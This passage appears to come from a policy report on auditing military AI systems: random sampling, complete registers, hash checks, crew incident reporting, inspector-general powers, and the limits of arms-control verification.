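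Most of the answers in GAO's survey are closest to the document check, because they concern what officials had written into guidance and requirements. The Pentagon's inspector general also ended up checking documents. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024), the inspector general had planned to examine how the Chief Digital and AI Office bought and developed AI, but reviewed only that office's basic policies because they were so overdue. A directive due in June 2022 was still a draft two years later.

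One of its recommendations was to complete and publish a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The office supplied an approved plan, and the inspectors closed the recommendation. That was fair, since they had asked for a plan, but the closure doesn't show that anyone followed the plan.

Inspectors learn more by checking which tools staff use. In a civilian example, FedScoop reports that the inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs found clinical staff using AI chat tools without proper oversight. The department had limited ability to monitor the tools' errors, which put patients at risk.

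### Random audits and the register behind them

Monitors can check a random sample of systems, since few could thoroughly examine every one. Suppose an army has 200 AI systems and 20 of them break the testing rules. If an auditor picks 20 systems at random, the chance that the first complies is 180/200, the chance that the second also complies is 179/199, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives about an 11 per cent chance that every system picked complies, so the audit has about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one non-compliant system.

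That figure holds only if the auditor recognises every violation. If a quick look at the file reveals only half of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 65 per cent. Rare violations are also harder to catch. If only 4 of the 200 systems break the rules, a sample of 20 has about a 35 per cent chance of including one, and the auditor would have to examine 87 systems to raise that chance to 90 per cent. An auditor who finds no violations in a sample of 20 still can't rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that as many as 26 of the 200 systems break the rules.

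An auditor should always check the most dangerous systems, because a single untested targeting system could do great harm. If there are 15 high-risk systems and time for 20 audits, the auditor could examine all 15 and pick the other five at random from the lower-risk systems. Programme offices should not know in advance which five will be picked, or they will tidy up those files and neglect the others.

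Random sampling also requires a complete register. Suppose 10 of the 20 offending systems are missing from it, perhaps because a unit adopted them without telling anyone. The auditor now draws 20 systems from a list of 190, and the chance of including an offender falls to about 68 per cent. The missing systems cannot be selected, and they are the ones most likely to have skipped their tests. The Pentagon's count of 378 projects was probably incomplete, and in 2022 GAO found that the department's AI inventory left out classified activities. An auditor can look for missing systems by comparing the register with contracts, network records and what users in a few units say they use.

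Each entry in the register should link to the exact version that testers examined. A unit's computer could then automatically report the hash of its installed model, and the monitor would need to visit only units whose hash didn't match that of the tested version, plus a few chosen at random. Some visits would still be necessary because the hash wouldn't reveal that a unit had started using an unchanged model for a new purpose.

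### Reports from the people who use the system

Crews sometimes notice faults that no audit would find, such as a targeting aid that keeps confusing ambulances with lorries after a software update. They may keep quiet if a report could harm their career or embarrass their commander. To address this, American civil aviation lets pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that could punish them. An armed force could similarly have crews send AI incident reports to a safety team outside the chain of command, and promise not to punish honest mistakes.

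Changes to the Pentagon's complaint process may discourage reports of rule-breaking. In September 2025 Hegseth ordered military inspectors general to assess the credibility of each complaint within seven days and dismiss those they don't find credible, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul Sparks Oversight Alarm*. He said the process had been "weaponized" and put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers" in control (The Star's *'Assault on oversight'* (2025)). Faster decisions would help people who are falsely accused, but investigators may need more than a week to retrieve an AI system's logs and judge whether a complaint about it is plausible.

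The order also requires inspectors to track repeat complainants. An operator who reports a recurring fault each time it happens could be tracked as one. House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* objects to another rule, which generally prevents investigations of complaints filed more than a year after the event. Errors in targeting data can take longer than that to surface. Analysts reportedly noticed in 2019, seven years before the strike on the Minab school, that the site's use had changed.

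A complaint must also go to someone other than its subject. In July 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officials had sent complaints about the leaders of a retirement home for veterans to the home itself for review. The case did not involve AI, but a programme office that reviewed complaints about its own software would have the same conflict of interest.

Monitors can estimate how much goes unreported by reading a random sample of logs. If a sample of 500 missions contains 20 near misses and crews reported only 5, roughly a quarter of near misses reach the safety team. Repeating the check would show whether a later rise in reports came from more near misses or fuller reporting. This method misses any fault that leaves no trace in the logs, so crews' accounts are still essential.

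### Suppliers' records and the power to stop use

An auditor can't judge a test without records that often belong to the supplier. The Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Marine Corps' responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. Either problem would limit even a good auditor to reviewing documents. Contracts should therefore give auditors access to training records, known faults and update history, including records held by subcontractors. The government also needs its own repository for test results. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that GAO, in a separate review, asked whether the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation needs its own repository, because the office relies on one that a contractor manages.

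Finding a violation achieves little if nobody has to act on it. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, and in August 2024 it sent a plan that it said needed more money. By September 2025 it had provided no further information.

An auditor who can switch off a targeting system could do so in the middle of a battle, without knowing what the unit would use instead. A safer rule would require a named commander to respond to the auditor's findings within a fixed time, say seven days for a high-risk system. The commander would have to stop using the system, restrict it or accept the risk in writing. If the deadline passed without a decision, the system's approval would lapse. The auditor could report each accepted risk to someone more senior than the commander.

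### Who should do the monitoring?

The table compares five possible monitors, using the American bodies as the main examples.

| Monitor | Access | Skill | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service itself | Immediate, including units and logs | Knows the system and its crews best | Low, because it wants the system | Can stop use at once |
| A ministry office | Good if the services cooperate | Can bring AI specialists together | Moderate, but low if its head must also field AI quickly | Can change rules and approvals |
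| An inspector general | Legal right to people and records | Strong on investigations, often weaker on AI | Fairly high, but open to dismissal | Recommends changes |
| A national auditor | Wide, but often slow | Strong on audits, has to build up AI expertise | High, because it works for the legislature | Recommends changes and publishes findings |
| A legislative committee | Briefings and restricted reports | Few technical staff | Outside the ministry, but subject to party loyalty | Can withhold money and change the law |

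The inspector general has unusually good access. In the June 2026 memorandum announcing its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), the DoD Office of Inspector General cites its legal right to any people and materials it considers necessary. The follow-up will check the status of open recommendations from five earlier evaluations, including one on how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated Maven. But the public can't learn what the Maven evaluation found, because the office lists it as classified, with no redacted version.

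The office's independence is also less secure than its formal status suggests. By October 2025, President Trump had fired at least 17 inspectors general across the government, according to The Star. An inspector general who fears dismissal may still investigate, but could choose a less sensitive subject.

GAO is better protected from the Pentagon because it works for Congress. It has a framework for examining AI from design through to continuous monitoring, and its *AI Strategy* (2026) lists an "AI-ready workforce" among its five pillars. But GAO is slow. Its audit of Responsible AI took two years, long enough for a supplier releasing a model every month to release 24. During the audit, the department reorganised the office under examination and adopted a new AI strategy.

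Congress has the most power but depends on others for information. Lawmakers gave the Director's office 60 days from the passage of a 2026 spending law to report on how its reorganisation had affected testing. The committees had not received the report by May 2026, according to Defense News. They could withhold money until it arrived, but cutting the budget of an office that had already lost half its staff might reduce testing further.

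It would make sense for the services to check continuously that fielded versions match their records, and for an auditor outside the ministry to repeat some of those checks each year on a random sample. If the auditor found many more mismatches than a service had reported, legislators would know not to trust that service's figures. Britain could add such a sample to its annual statements of AI ethical assurance.

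### Why other states would struggle to check

Arms-control inspectors have traditionally counted things that are hard to hide or copy. Under the 2010 New START treaty, for example, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on selected missiles. A government can copy software to a hundred drones in minutes, far faster than it could build a hundred missiles. It can also remove a prohibited function before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

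A hash could show that the software on a drone matches the file a government registered, but not what the software does. To learn that, foreign inspectors would need to run it on their own test images, and the results could show them how to defeat it. The government might instead let them submit images to a sealed computer that returns only a total score. Inspectors would then need proof that the computer was running the same software as the drones, and the score might still not reveal a rule that takes effect only in wartime.

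Inspectors could check physical features and procedures more easily than software. They might confirm that a drone has a working link to a human operator, or watch a crew practise calling off an attack. These checks would give some reassurance about human control, but the host could change the software to ignore the link after the inspectors left. For now, states can probably learn more by testing software they share with allies than by inspecting a rival's.

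### The cost in experts and paperwork

Critics object that monitoring would take experts away from testing, and such experts are already scarce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials in some American agencies found it hard to get data scientists and similar experts even to evaluate companies' proposals. Regular council meetings also won't by themselves make any system safer, and in January Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

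Auditing only a sample of systems limits the staff needed. If two specialists spend three weeks on each of 20 systems, the audits take 120 person-weeks, or a little under three people working for a year. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division has more vacant posts than that, with seven. Other staff can check the documents and compare the hashes. The audits don't have to delay fielding, because auditors can examine systems that units already use.

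The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because offices will produce whatever auditors count. If auditors reward complete files, programme managers will assign people to write reports instead of running tests. Auditors can reduce this by scoring offices mainly on whether the tests were sound and whether the fielded systems match those tested, and by accepting the testers' working records instead of a separate compliance report. They should also ask who has used each required document to make a decision, and recommend dropping those that nobody has used.
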